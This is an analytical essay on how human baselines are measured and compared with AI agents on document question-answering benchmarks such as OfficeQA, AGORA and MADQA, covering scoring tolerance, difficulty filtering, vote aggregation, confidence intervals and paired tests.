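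Clean text could still have helped AGORA's annotators in smaller ways. Searching a text file finds every exact match, while searching old scans misses any word the OCR garbled. People can also copy a number from a text file instead of retyping it. Neither advantage prevents the most common error in OfficeQA's oracle condition, which was choosing the wrong figure from the right page.

### What strict scoring does

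Neither benchmark gives partial credit for a number. OfficeQA measures the relative error, |answer − gold| ÷ |gold|, and by default accepts only an error of zero. If the gold answer is 543 million, then 543.1 million is wrong, though the scoring program ignores differences in punctuation and common abbreviations. AGORA is also strict, and its questions often require two or three decimal places, so strict scoring alone can't explain why people did well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

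People may lose more points on OfficeQA because its questions require a lot of copying. The tax receipts question needs 14 figures. A person who reads and types each figure correctly 98% of the time would get all 14 right only about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴), and a single wrong digit can change the slope. Among the Pro questions, 62% need more than basic arithmetic.

A looser rule would accept some of the human errors. Writing 0.8525 instead of 0.88525 is a 3.7% error, which a 5% tolerance would accept but a 1% tolerance would not. The answer of 19.519 trillion is only 0.0016% off once converted to millions. A manager reading a summary would probably accept it, but an auditor checking a ledger would not. Choosing the wrong row can produce an error of any size, so a tolerance would accept those answers only by chance.

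Agents also get no credit for near misses. One agent, asked for a five-year total of government-held debt, used figures from the June 2010 bulletin instead of the revised ones in September, and its total was off by $21 million, or 0.01%. Databricks defends the strict rule by saying that its customers need exact figures and that being off by one on an invoice number can be disastrous. That reasoning holds for invoice numbers but applies less clearly to a debt total in the trillions.

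A better argument for strict scoring is that a loose rule would give models credit for estimating from memory, when the benchmark is supposed to test whether answers come from the documents. Without any documents, the three models answered fewer than 3% of the Pro questions exactly, but they came within 5% of the gold answer on 17–24% of them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues dealt with this by scoring people and agents at several tolerances, from 0% to 5%, which separates near misses from complete failures.

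### Time, care and the agents' harness

People often catch wrong units and missing digits when they check their work, so the time and effort they spent matter. Databricks first announced that people averaged 50 minutes per question on a representative sample, but the average in the later test was 31.4 minutes. The samples may have differed in difficulty, and people may also have hurried because they knew they were being timed.

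Guo and colleagues don't say how many annotators AGORA used, how long they took or whether they had a time limit. The agents had up to an hour per question. If the annotators spent two hours on each question and checked their work, the extra care could account for much of their higher score. Like the explanation based on VeriWeb's short time limit, this one is plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing times.

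For the agents, the harness made a clear difference. OfficeQA's agents ran in their makers' own harnesses, with a wide choice of tools. AGORA's main test used mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.5's most common problem in that setup was running out of context, turns or time, which contributed to failure on a quarter of the questions.

Guo and colleagues reran the 104-task subset in two fuller harnesses. GPT-5.5's score rose from 54.8% to 68.3% in OpenHands and to 60.6% in OpenClaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained nearly six points in OpenHands but lost almost five in OpenClaw, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fell from 11.5% to 2.9% in OpenHands. If GPT-5.5 made the same 13.5-point gain on the 40 questions that people answered, it would score about 68%, and people would still lead it, by 14 points instead of 27.5.

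### How difficulty filtering can create a gap

Difficulty filtering means removing questions that chosen AI models already answer correctly. Benchmark makers do it because a question that every model gets right can't show which models are better. Filtering can also create a gap between people and agents where none existed.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The gap between them is zero. If the benchmark's makers then keep only the 200 questions that the model missed, the person still scores 80%, because those questions are no harder for the person than the rest.

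The model's score on a fresh run depends on how consistently it fails the same questions. If it fails them every time, it scores 0% and the gap becomes 80 points. If its failures are random, with an 80% chance of success on every question, it scores 80% again and the gap stays at zero.

Real models fall in between. Suppose a model always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions and has an eight-in-nine chance of answering each of the other 900 correctly. It still gets about 800 right. The 200 it misses are the 100 it always fails and about 100 on which it was unlucky. On a fresh run it would solve about 89 of the unlucky ones, for a score of 44% on those 200 and a gap of 36 points.

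Let p be the model's chance of solving a question, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of V across questions. If the model retries the questions it missed, its expected score on them is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the mean of (1 − p), or 0.8 − 5V. V is 0 if the model has the same chance on every question, and 0.16 if it always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the rest.

The assumption that the person's and the model's mistakes are unrelated favors the person. A badly printed table or an ambiguous sentence makes a question harder for both, so people's scores usually fall on a filtered set too, though by less than the model's.

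OfficeQA shows how large the effect can be. The same three agents that averaged 50.0% with PDFs on 30 questions from the Full set averaged 34.1% on the Pro set. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues created the Pro set by running two earlier agents, based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and removing the 113 questions that both answered correctly. If people found the remaining questions no harder than the removed ones, they would still score about 34.6% on Pro, and selection alone would eliminate the agents' 15-point lead. People would probably score lower, because Pro questions tend to require more pages and more advanced calculations, but nobody has tested people on Pro alone.

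### What AGORA's filter removed

OfficeQA's annotators worked on questions from the Full set, which includes the ones that agents found easy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had removed only questions that models could answer from memory. AGORA's annotators worked on a more heavily filtered set. Guo and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from memory, then gave the rest to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and discarded every task that all three solved. This filter is milder than the one in the example, since a task stayed in if at least one of the three models missed it.

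Guo and colleagues worried that the filter might be unfair to the panel's own models, so they ran two models from outside the panel on 102 of the discarded tasks. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 92.2% of them and GLM-5.1 solved 95.1%. On the tasks the filter kept, they scored 59.4% and 50.0%. The team concludes that the discarded tasks were easy for strong models in general, and that the filter doesn't seem to favor particular models.

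That is good evidence that AGORA ranks models fairly, but it is also a reason for caution in comparing agents with people. The filter removed tasks that agents solve almost every time, and no person attempted any of them. People might have solved 95% of those tasks too, or they might have made their usual number of mistakes.

Restoring the discarded tasks would almost certainly narrow the gap, but would be much less likely to reverse it. If people scored 82.5% on the discarded tasks, as they did on the others, Gemini would lead overall only if those tasks made up more than 70% of the original pool. If people scored above 92% on them, people would stay ahead however many tasks were discarded. Guo and colleagues don't give the total number discarded.

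The results by field offer another clue, because the filter affected some fields much more than others. The audit was meant to take up to 24 discarded tasks from each field that had any. It included none from health, law or technology, and only six from finance.

| Fields | Discarded tasks in the audit | People | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, law, technology | None | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
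| Finance | 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Agriculture, architecture, business, education | 24 each | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Where the filter seems to have removed no tasks, people and the two models scored about the same. In the four fields where it removed many, people answered five more of the 20 questions correctly than Gemini did. Filtering would produce this pattern, but finance doesn't fit it, because people had their biggest lead there even though the filter removed very little. With five questions per field, one or two different answers would change the pattern, and the fields also differ in ways other than filtering.

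AGORA also reworded its questions to make the evidence harder to find. An AI agent drafted them, automated tests flagged terms that would lead to the evidence within one or two searches, and the agent replaced those terms with descriptions. This is why the housing question gives no titles. OfficeQA's questions usually name the statistic needed. People may be better than agents at recognizing a report from a roundabout description, but Guo and colleagues didn't test people or agents on the original wording. The agents' mistakes are loosely consistent with this explanation. For nearly all the models, the main causes of error were skipping a necessary document, taking the wrong value from the right document and ignoring a stated requirement.

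Filtering lowers agents' scores much more than people's, so it can explain why agents didn't do much better on AGORA than on OfficeQA, but not why people did. AGORA's original questions were probably easier than OfficeQA's for both people and agents, perhaps because the text was clean and the annotators took their time. The filter then lowered the agents' scores and left people's high. Testing people on a sample of the discarded tasks would show whether this is right, and it would be cheap because the tasks already exist.

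### Full, Pro and newer scores

Most published OfficeQA results are for the Pro set, so they aren't comparable with the human score, which comes from a sample of the Full set. On the same 30 questions, the three agents averaged 15 points higher than people. Comparing the agents' 34.1% average on Pro with people's 34.6% on the Full sample would wrongly suggest a tie.

The labels for the question sets aren't reliable either. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports on 100 "OfficeQA Pro" questions, 50 hard and 50 easy. That mix is much closer to the Full set, where 54% of the questions are hard. Anyone comparing scores needs to check which questions each team used as well as the label.

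Agents have improved quickly on Pro. In March 2026, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 36.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 48.1% with the original PDFs. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) gives 50% for GPT-5.5, the best result at the time, and Databricks later named Claude Fable 5 the new leader. Agents already outscored people on the Full sample in March, so newer ones have probably extended that lead. On AGORA, the best agent Guo and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, scored 68.3%, below people's 82.5%. However, the two scores come from different samples, and stronger models have appeared since.

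Databricks has since built a harder benchmark, described in *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*. It has 90 questions on a new archive of about 120,000 pages of US government accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question needs 6.7 source documents on average, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. Four leading agents, including ones based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' harnesses. The same four models averaged 52.8% in Databricks' own harness, and the best configuration reached 60%. The announcement gives no human baseline.

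The first OfficeQA announcement promised a contest between AI agents and teams of people, but all 11 university teams ran agents when it was held in 2026 on the V2 questions. Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup* reports an average score of about 41% and a winning score of 63.3%, by a team from Stanford. People could help their agents, but each round allowed only 15 minutes for 15 questions, and OfficeQA's annotators had needed about half an hour per question. The scores therefore reflect how well the teams built and ran their agents rather than how well people can do the work themselves.

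## Turning several people's answers into one number

OfficeQA collected several people's answers to each question. There are at least four ways to combine such answers, and the choice can determine whether an agent appears better or worse than people.

### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, answer the same ten questions.

| Questions | Ana | Ben | Carla |
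|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | right | right |
| 3–5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6–7 | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Ana gets eight of the ten questions right, Ben six and Carla four, so the average person scores 60%. The majority answer scores 70%, because at least two people are right on each of questions 1 to 7. Ana, the best person overall, scores 80%. Taking the best attempt on each question gives 90%, because question 10 is the only one nobody gets right. An agent that averages 75% over many runs is 15 points ahead of the average person and 5 ahead of the majority, but 5 points behind Ana and 15 behind the best attempts.

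The average belongs with an agent's single-run accuracy, since both describe one attempt at each question.

Scoring the majority answer measures how well a small team does when its members work separately and then vote. Voting helps when people are usually right and make different mistakes. If three people each solve 80% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If each solves 60%, the majority is right on 65%, and if each solves 40%, it is right on 35%.

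The team also needs a rule for ties, which are common when the answer can be any number and three people may give three different ones. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) tested people on two-choice questions about images and counted a tied vote as correct. Under that rule, six people guessing at random would be marked correct as a group on 66% of the questions, although each would average only 50%. The paper used the vote to compare which questions people and models missed, and reported the plain average as its human baseline.

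The best person's score is partly luck. If three equally able people all had a 60% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, the highest of their scores would average about 68%. With ten people, it would average about 74%. A team can remove this bias by picking the best person on half the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

Scoring a group by its best attempt on each question requires an answer key. An office can vote on an answer without knowing which one is correct, but it can pick the best of three figures only if someone can check them. The best-attempt score is therefore an upper limit on what the group could have delivered.

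### Two people against two runs

Best-attempt scores rise quickly with group size. If two people each solve 60% of tasks and their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of tasks, so at least one succeeds on 84%. Three such people would reach 94% and five would reach 99%, even though each person still solves only 60%. If the two people solve the same tasks, the score stays at 60%.

Most pairs fall in between. Let r be the correlation between their successes, which is 1 if they solve the same tasks and 0 if their results are unrelated. The best-of-two score is 0.84 − 0.24r, or 72% when r is 0.5. The score exceeds 84% when r is negative, as it might be for an accountant and a lawyer who read the same merger file and each solve what the other can't.

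The fair comparison for a best-of-two human baseline is the best of two agent runs, scored the same way. An agent that solves 70% of tasks in a single run looks 14 points worse than two people with a joint score of 84%. If its failures in a second run were independent of those in the first, the agent would reach 91% and lead by 7 points. But agents often repeat their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the agent would reach 80.5% and still trail. The single-run score isn't enough to calculate the best-of-two score, so evaluators need to run the agent twice.

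A team with more than two runs per task can use all of them to estimate pass@2, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in two attempts. If the agent solved a task in s of n runs, the chance that two runs picked at random include a success is 1 − C(n − s, 2)/C(n, 2), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, two successes in six runs give 1 − 6/15, or 60%. Averaging this chance over all tasks gives pass@2.

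Scoring people and agents the same way also means selecting their attempts the same way. If a marker chooses the better of two human reports but the agent has to choose which of its own to submit, the comparison favors people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models plan research experiments, compared the best expert attempt on each task with an average over model runs. This favored the experts, so it strengthens the finding that the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat them.

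### "Superhuman" scores on language tests

Inconsistent rules for combining people's answers were already a problem when language models began to beat human baselines. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined claims that models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. On six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, at least one of the five leading systems beat the human score, and people ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard.

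SuperGLUE's human scores were a mix of individual scores and scores for majority votes. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score was the average of four individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. On most of the other tasks, it was the score for a majority vote, usually of five people. The first version of SQuAD marked one person's answer against other people's answers, which Declerck and colleagues think underestimated human performance. The second version used a majority vote.

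On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they answered 100 of 3,245 questions and scored 89.0%. The best of the five systems scored 92.4% on the full set. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead is weak evidence that it was better.

Voting also doesn't help when the answer key itself is doubtful. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six items from WiC, and the majority agreed with the key on only three. Most of them thought "line" had different meanings in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line", but the key marks the meanings as the same. The items were probably chosen because they looked debatable, so the result is weak evidence of the error rate of the whole test.

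Declerck and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, in which keeping only the questions that five annotators agreed on shifted the comparison in people's favor by more than 3 points on average. They take this as a sign that unclear guidelines had lowered people's scores. Part of the change is automatic, though, because dropping questions that divide people also drops many that people get wrong.

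Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support claims of superhuman performance, but didn't show that people were still better either. They asked benchmark makers to state the number of participants and the rule for combining their answers, and to publish each person's answers so others could recalculate the score under a different rule.

Three years later, many benchmarks still don't meet even the simplest of these requests. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers behind the visual question benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a testing toolkit, as of January 2026. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people, which leaves at most 21 that reported both. Some of the papers probably predate the 2023 critique, so the count is a better guide to the benchmarks in use than to recent practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review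 of language model benchmarks, found that only 16.0% of them used any statistical testing.

Developers' reports fall short of written standards. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the uncertainty of a human score and to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard. The reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three omitted a few.

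HumanVQA reports its results more fully. A hundred online participants gave four to nine answers to every question in each of four viewing conditions, and the team plans to release all of them. When people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they averaged 81.0%. To estimate the uncertainty, Kang and colleagues redrew the participants at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time, then did the same with the questions. Both methods gave a 95% range from just over 79% to just over 82%.

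Even with a precise baseline, whether models count as superhuman depends on how people were tested. Six of the 20 models beat the 81.0%, but 13 beat the 66.9% that people averaged when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards.

### The margin of error on a gap

A gap is the difference between two estimates, so it carries the uncertainty of both. If people get a share p₁ of n₁ questions right and an agent gets a share p₂ of n₂, a rough 95% interval for the gap is

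(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

On AGORA, people got 33 of 40 questions right and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 24 of 40, a gap of 0.825 − 0.600 = 0.225. The standard error of the gap is √(0.00361 + 0.00600) = 0.098, which gives a 95% margin of 0.192 and an interval from about 3 to 42 percentage points. People were probably ahead, but their lead could be small or large. Two scores can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap slightly, as these do (71% to 94% for people and 45% to 75% for Gemini), so the interval to check is the one for the gap.

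The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. AGORA's annotators and Gemini answered the same 40, and a paired test makes use of that. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired right-or-wrong results, ignores the questions that both sides solved or both missed. Let b be the number that only people solved and c the number that only the model solved. If the two sides were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and b and c should be about equal. With large counts, the difference is significant at the 5% level when

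(b − c)²/(b + c) > 3.84.

With small counts it is better to calculate the probability exactly. When b is larger than c, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c).

This is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if people and the model were equally good. The matching rough interval for the gap, over n shared questions, is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

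Guo and colleagues give AGORA's human results by field but not by question, so we don't know b, the number of questions that people solved and Gemini missed, or c, the number that Gemini solved and people missed. People solved nine more questions than Gemini did, so b − c = 9. People missed seven questions, so c is at most 7. The totals for each field are compatible with every split from 9–0 to 16–7, and the table shows four of these eight possibilities.

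| Only people solved | Only Gemini solved | Exact p-value | Rough 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 10 to 35 points |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 | 4 to 41 points |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 | 2 to 43 points |
| 16 | 7 | 0.093 | 0 to 45 points |

The same two scores can therefore be strong evidence of a human lead or fall short of the usual 5% threshold. In the last two rows, the rough interval stays just above zero although the exact p-value is above 0.05, which can happen with counts this small. If people's and Gemini's mistakes were unrelated, Gemini would have solved about four questions that people missed (40 × 0.175 × 0.6 = 4.2). Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, which would make that number smaller. The p-value is therefore probably below 0.05, but confirming it would require a table of results for each of the 40 questions.

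The interval of 3 to 42 points is probably too wide in one respect. Guo and colleagues matched the sample to the models' full-benchmark scores, so Gemini's 60.0% is less affected by chance than a score on 40 questions drawn purely at random. If only the human score were uncertain, the interval would be about 11 to 34 points.

The interval may also be too narrow because it was calculated as if the 40 human answers were independent. If four annotators answered ten questions each, one careless annotator could lower the human score by several points. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the human score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If it makes no difference who answers, ρ is 0. With ten answers each and a ρ of only 0.1, the variance nearly doubles and the interval widens to about 0 to 45 points. The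 team has not published the number of annotators, so nobody outside it can make this correction.

### What 30 questions and three people can support

Three people answering OfficeQA's 30 sampled questions should produce 90 answers. *OfficeQA Pro* reports a human average of 34.6% with the whole archive, but 31 correct answers out of 90 would be 34.4% and 32 would be 35.6%. The study's other averages do match a total of 90. The human average of 51.1% in the oracle condition is 46 of 90, and the agents' average of 50.0% with the whole archive is 45 of 90. Some human answers may be missing from the whole-archive test (28 correct out of 81 would give 34.6%), or the figure may be a misprint. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion, but readers can't resolve it without the individual answers.

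Ninety answers to 30 questions give less information than answers to 90 different questions, because all three people who answer a question are likely to get it wrong if it depends on a confusing table in a document. The same correction applies, with m as the number of answers per question. The table below uses it for both people and agents working from PDFs, at three levels of correlation between answers to the same question. A negative gap means that the agents did better.

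| Correlation | Whole archive (gap −15.4) | Exact pages (gap −20.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to −1 | −34 to −6 |
| 0.5 | −36 to +5 | −40 to 0 |
| 1 | −40 to +9 | −44 to +4 |

Pairing the results by question would narrow these ranges if people and agents tended to struggle with the same questions. Even so, the data support only the claim that these agents probably did better than these three people on questions of this kind. They can't establish whether the lead was 5 points or 30. There are also too few questions to rank the agents against one another, since a single agent's score on 30 questions has a margin of error of up to 18 points either way.

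We can learn even less from three people about others who might do the same job. Suppose the three had scored 8, 10 and 13 out of 30. Their average would be 34%, but the 95% interval for the average of the wider group they came from would be about 14% to 55%. With only three people, the margin is 4.30 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Redrawing participants at random, as Kang and colleagues did, would not help much, because three people can form only ten different groups of three, even if the same person can be drawn more than once. Adding questions would make each person's score more precise, but only adding people would show how much people differ.

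Databricks could instead have collected 90 answers by having nine people answer ten questions each, with no question repeated. Covering 90 different questions and three times as many people would have given a better estimate of how the average person does, and the agents could easily have answered the extra questions. But with only one answer per question, there is no majority to take and no way to tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a careless reader. Shaik and colleagues, whose baseline has the same limitation, leave a larger test with several people per question to future work.

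## Comparing people and agents question by question

Two solvers can each get 80% of a test right and miss different questions. Their averages don't show whether they did, so checking requires each solver's result on every question. AGORA doesn't report those results for people. The published figures for MADQA, a PDF benchmark, are detailed enough to examine whether people and an agent with the same average succeed on the same questions.

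### One search engine for both sides

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026) describes MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs. Snowflake, a data company, built it with the University of Oxford and other partners. The PDFs come from DocumentCloud, a site where news outlets and government agencies post documents. They total 18,619 pages and include annual reports, search warrants, menus and yearbooks. Professional annotators wrote the questions by hand. About 83% need only one page, 8% need several pages of one document and 9% need pages from different documents. One question asks for the total excess revenue from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers all six years, so the solver has to find two reports and add up their figures.

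The human baseline covers the 500 test questions. People typed keywords into a search engine that ranks pages with BM25, a standard formula that favors pages containing the query's words, especially the rarer ones. The software logged every query, page view and timestamp. The main group of agents used the same search engine and received images of the five best-matching pages after each search. They had up to ten turns per question and had to answer by the last one.

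This is close to a matched condition, except that people could open a document and page through it, while an agent saw a page only if a search returned it. The paper's account of the human test omits the number of participants and their qualifications, although McCaslin and colleagues' standard requires reporting both. The team divided the questions into 20 batches of 25, and each question appears to have had one human answer.

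People and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. In a separate oracle condition, people who were given the right pages scored 99.4%.

### The same score from different questions

People and Gemini got different results on 107 of the 500 questions. People solved 54 that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. Both missed another 33 questions and solved the remaining 360.

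| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 360 | 54 | 414 |
| People wrong | 53 | 33 | 86 |
| Total | 413 | 87 | 500 |

The totals are 82.8% and 82.6% instead of 82.2% because this analysis counts half-credit answers as right. MADQA's AI judge gives half credit to answers that are correct but wordy or badly formatted. The official score counts each of these as half a point, then divides the total by 0.98 to correct for right answers the judge rejects. If about 22 of people's 414 right answers earned half credit, people had 403 points, or 80.6%, and dividing by 0.98 gives 82.2%.

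A 54–53 split is the most even split possible for an odd total, so the exact p-value from McNemar's test is 1. The rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to +4 points, so either side could still be slightly better. *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) reports win–loss counts with an exact test for its paired comparisons between document agents. Human baselines would benefit from reporting both too.

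Cohen's kappa shows how much the two sets of results overlap beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions that both sides got right or both got wrong, which is (360 + 33)/500, or 0.786. The chance level, pₑ, is the share of matching results expected if their mistakes were unrelated, which is 0.828 × 0.826 + 0.172 × 0.174, or 0.714. Kappa is therefore 0.072/0.286, or about 0.25.

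Borchmann and colleagues report a kappa of 0.24. Moving two questions from "both wrong" to "both right" would produce their figure, so the difference is trivial. The correction for the judge's errors doesn't explain the difference, because a table built from the official 82.2% scores gives a higher kappa, 0.27. That table has 357 questions that both solved and 36 that neither solved.

In the table, Gemini solved 87% of the questions that people solved. It also failed 33 of the 86 questions that people failed, or 38%, whereas unrelated mistakes would have produced about 15 shared failures. These figures support a weaker claim than Borchmann and colleagues make when they conclude that people and Gemini "succeed on *different* questions". The lay summary of *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, also overstates the difference by describing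 their failures as almost entirely different.

Pairs of agents with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43. Two agents with the totals in the table and that kappa would get different results on about 82 questions, compared with 107 for people and Gemini. People and an agent therefore differ on about 25 more questions in 500 than two agents do.

Some of that extra difference may be carelessness. A person who skips a line on a random question will disagree with other people on it as well as with agents. Of the 86 questions that people missed, 24 had an average agent success rate of at least 70%, which suggests slips more than lack of ability. Having a second person answer every question would help settle this. If two people also had a kappa of only 0.25, the low agreement with Gemini would be weak evidence of a difference between people and agents. Running Gemini a second time would show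 how many of its failures were bad luck.

### What the 107 questions are worth

Borchmann and colleagues suggest that people and agents working together could do better than either alone. At least one side was right on 360 + 54 + 53 = 467 questions, so someone who chose the right answer whenever one side had it would score 93.4%, almost 11 points more than either side scored.

The 93.4%, like any best-attempt score, can be reached only by someone who knows which answers are right. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss on the 107 questions would give 82.7%, no better than using one side alone. A reviewer who chose correctly on three-quarters of them would reach 88%.

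The reviewer would check the questions where people and Gemini gave different answers, because at least one answer must be wrong when a question has only one right answer. Their answers would have differed on the 107 questions that only one of them got right, and perhaps on some of the 33 that both got wrong, so the reviewer would have up to 140 questions to check, or 28% of the test. Both cite their pages, which makes checking much faster than starting over. The reviewer would not notice a mistake if both had made the same one.

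This arrangement also requires a person to answer every question. People took 3.3 minutes per question on average, or about 27 hours for the whole test, before any reviewing. Using a second agent instead would take less human time. If two agents were each as accurate as Gemini and had a kappa of 0.43, at least one of them would answer about 91% of the questions correctly. Replacing one of them with a person would add about 13 questions out of 500, and only with a perfect reviewer.

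### Several pages of one document

The overall scores are tied, but the scores on one type of question differ widely. The table shows accuracy in percent. File Search is a Google service that retrieves passages and answers in a single step, without an agent's repeated searches.

| Solver | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
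| Gemini 3 Pro agent | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 agent | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with File Search | 78.6 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

On questions that needed several pages of one document, people outscored the best agents by 12.8 points. On questions that needed several documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored people by 10 points. Gemini and GPT-5 scored within two points of people on these questions, and some weaker agents scored far lower.

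The paper doesn't give the number of test questions of each type, but the spacing of the published scores fits about 84 one-document questions and 51 multi-document questions. With so few questions, the 95% margin is about 13 points on the gap between people and Gemini for one document, and about 16 points on the gap between people and Claude for several. People probably did better than Gemini within one document, but the order of people and Claude across documents could easily change with another sample. The same counts imply that people scored about 84% on single-page questions and Gemini about 87%, which is how Gemini made up for its lower score on the one-document questions.

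People's ability to turn pages may explain much of their lead. Someone who finds a table on page 40 can look at the notes on page 41. An agent has to write a query that retrieves page 41, which may not contain the words in its first query. Results from the whole benchmark fit this explanation. Five models averaged 61% on questions about several pages of one document and 76% on questions about several documents. Within one document, accuracy fell from 72% when the pages with the evidence were most similar in content to 35% when they were least similar. The number of pages between two pieces of evidence made little difference.

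Another reason, according to Borchmann and colleagues, is that questions about several documents often ask for an explicit comparison, such as which of two events came first, so the solver knows what to look for. Both reasons could be right. The File Search result suggests that the search tool causes at least some of the agents' trouble, because the same Gemini model scored 7 points higher on these questions with File Search than as an agent. Giving the agents a "next page" button and running the test again would show how much of people's lead comes from being able to turn pages.

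### Misreading a page and never finding it

Borchmann and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by the pages each solver cited. A solver may cite the wrong document, cite the wrong page of the right document, or cite a right page but still answer incorrectly. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all answers. The last column combines 17 agents, including some weak ones.

| Error | People | All agents |
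|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | 2.2% | 13.7% |
| Right document, wrong page | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Right page, wrong answer | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| No answer | about 1% | 4.8% |

People rarely looked in the wrong document, but they misread the right page almost as often as the agents did. One person, asked which types of pants a company does not allow, listed the ones it does. Another gave a calendar year when asked how long something took, and a third reported the second-largest penalty in a court case instead of the largest. Asked what water-related act Pennsylvania had introduced, one person took "act" to mean a deed and answered that the state had opened a bridge.

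The same difference appears in the questions that only people or only Gemini answered correctly. When only Gemini was right, 64% of people's errors were misreadings of a page they had found. When only people were right, 43% of Gemini's errors were misreadings of the page and another 43% were failures to find the document.

Individual agents failed in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the wrong document in 4.0% of its answers and misread the right page in 8.6%, much like people. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the wrong document in 21.4% of its answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model, gave up without answering 48.2% of the questions. Only some of the agents searched badly but read well.

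People scored 82.2% with search and 99.4% when given the right pages, a 17-point difference that Borchmann and colleagues attribute to the limits of the search tool. Those limits can't be the whole explanation, because on about 47 of the 86 questions people missed, they had already found at least one of the right pages. They may have overlooked a second page they needed, or read less carefully because they were also searching. Supplying the exact pages would fix both problems.

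The 99.4% also doesn't show that people read better than agents, because the paper reports no agent scores in the oracle condition. In OfficeQA, where people and agents both received the exact pages, agents scored 20 points higher. OfficeQA's questions involve much more calculation, so the result might not carry over to MADQA, but testing the agents on MADQA with the right pages would be easy.

### Accuracy after each search

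The software logged every query, so Borchmann and colleagues could plot how many questions each solver had answered correctly after each search. After a single query, people had answered about 50% of all questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had answered about 12%, and it needed up to nine searches to catch up. Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* summarizes this as agents working five times as hard as people.

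That comparison is between the largest number of searches Gemini needed and the one or two that people typically needed. The average number of searches per question would be a fairer measure for both. The contrast between 50% and 12% also exaggerates how much better people are at searching. The first query found the right document about 80% of the time for people and 70% for Gemini, so Gemini must often have already found the right document and kept searching. It may have been checking its answer, or looking for a page that a person would have reached by scrolling. The chart would show only one step for a person who read 20 pages after one query.

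It's also not quite clear what counts as a step for the agents. The paper measures effort by the number of tool calls, and in the agents' harness, giving an answer is a tool call. If the count included that call, "one step" would mean answering without searching. Models that guessed without seeing any documents got between 9% and 15% right, and 12% falls within that range. The paper describes the steps as queries, so this probably isn't what happened, but checking the agents' logs would settle it.

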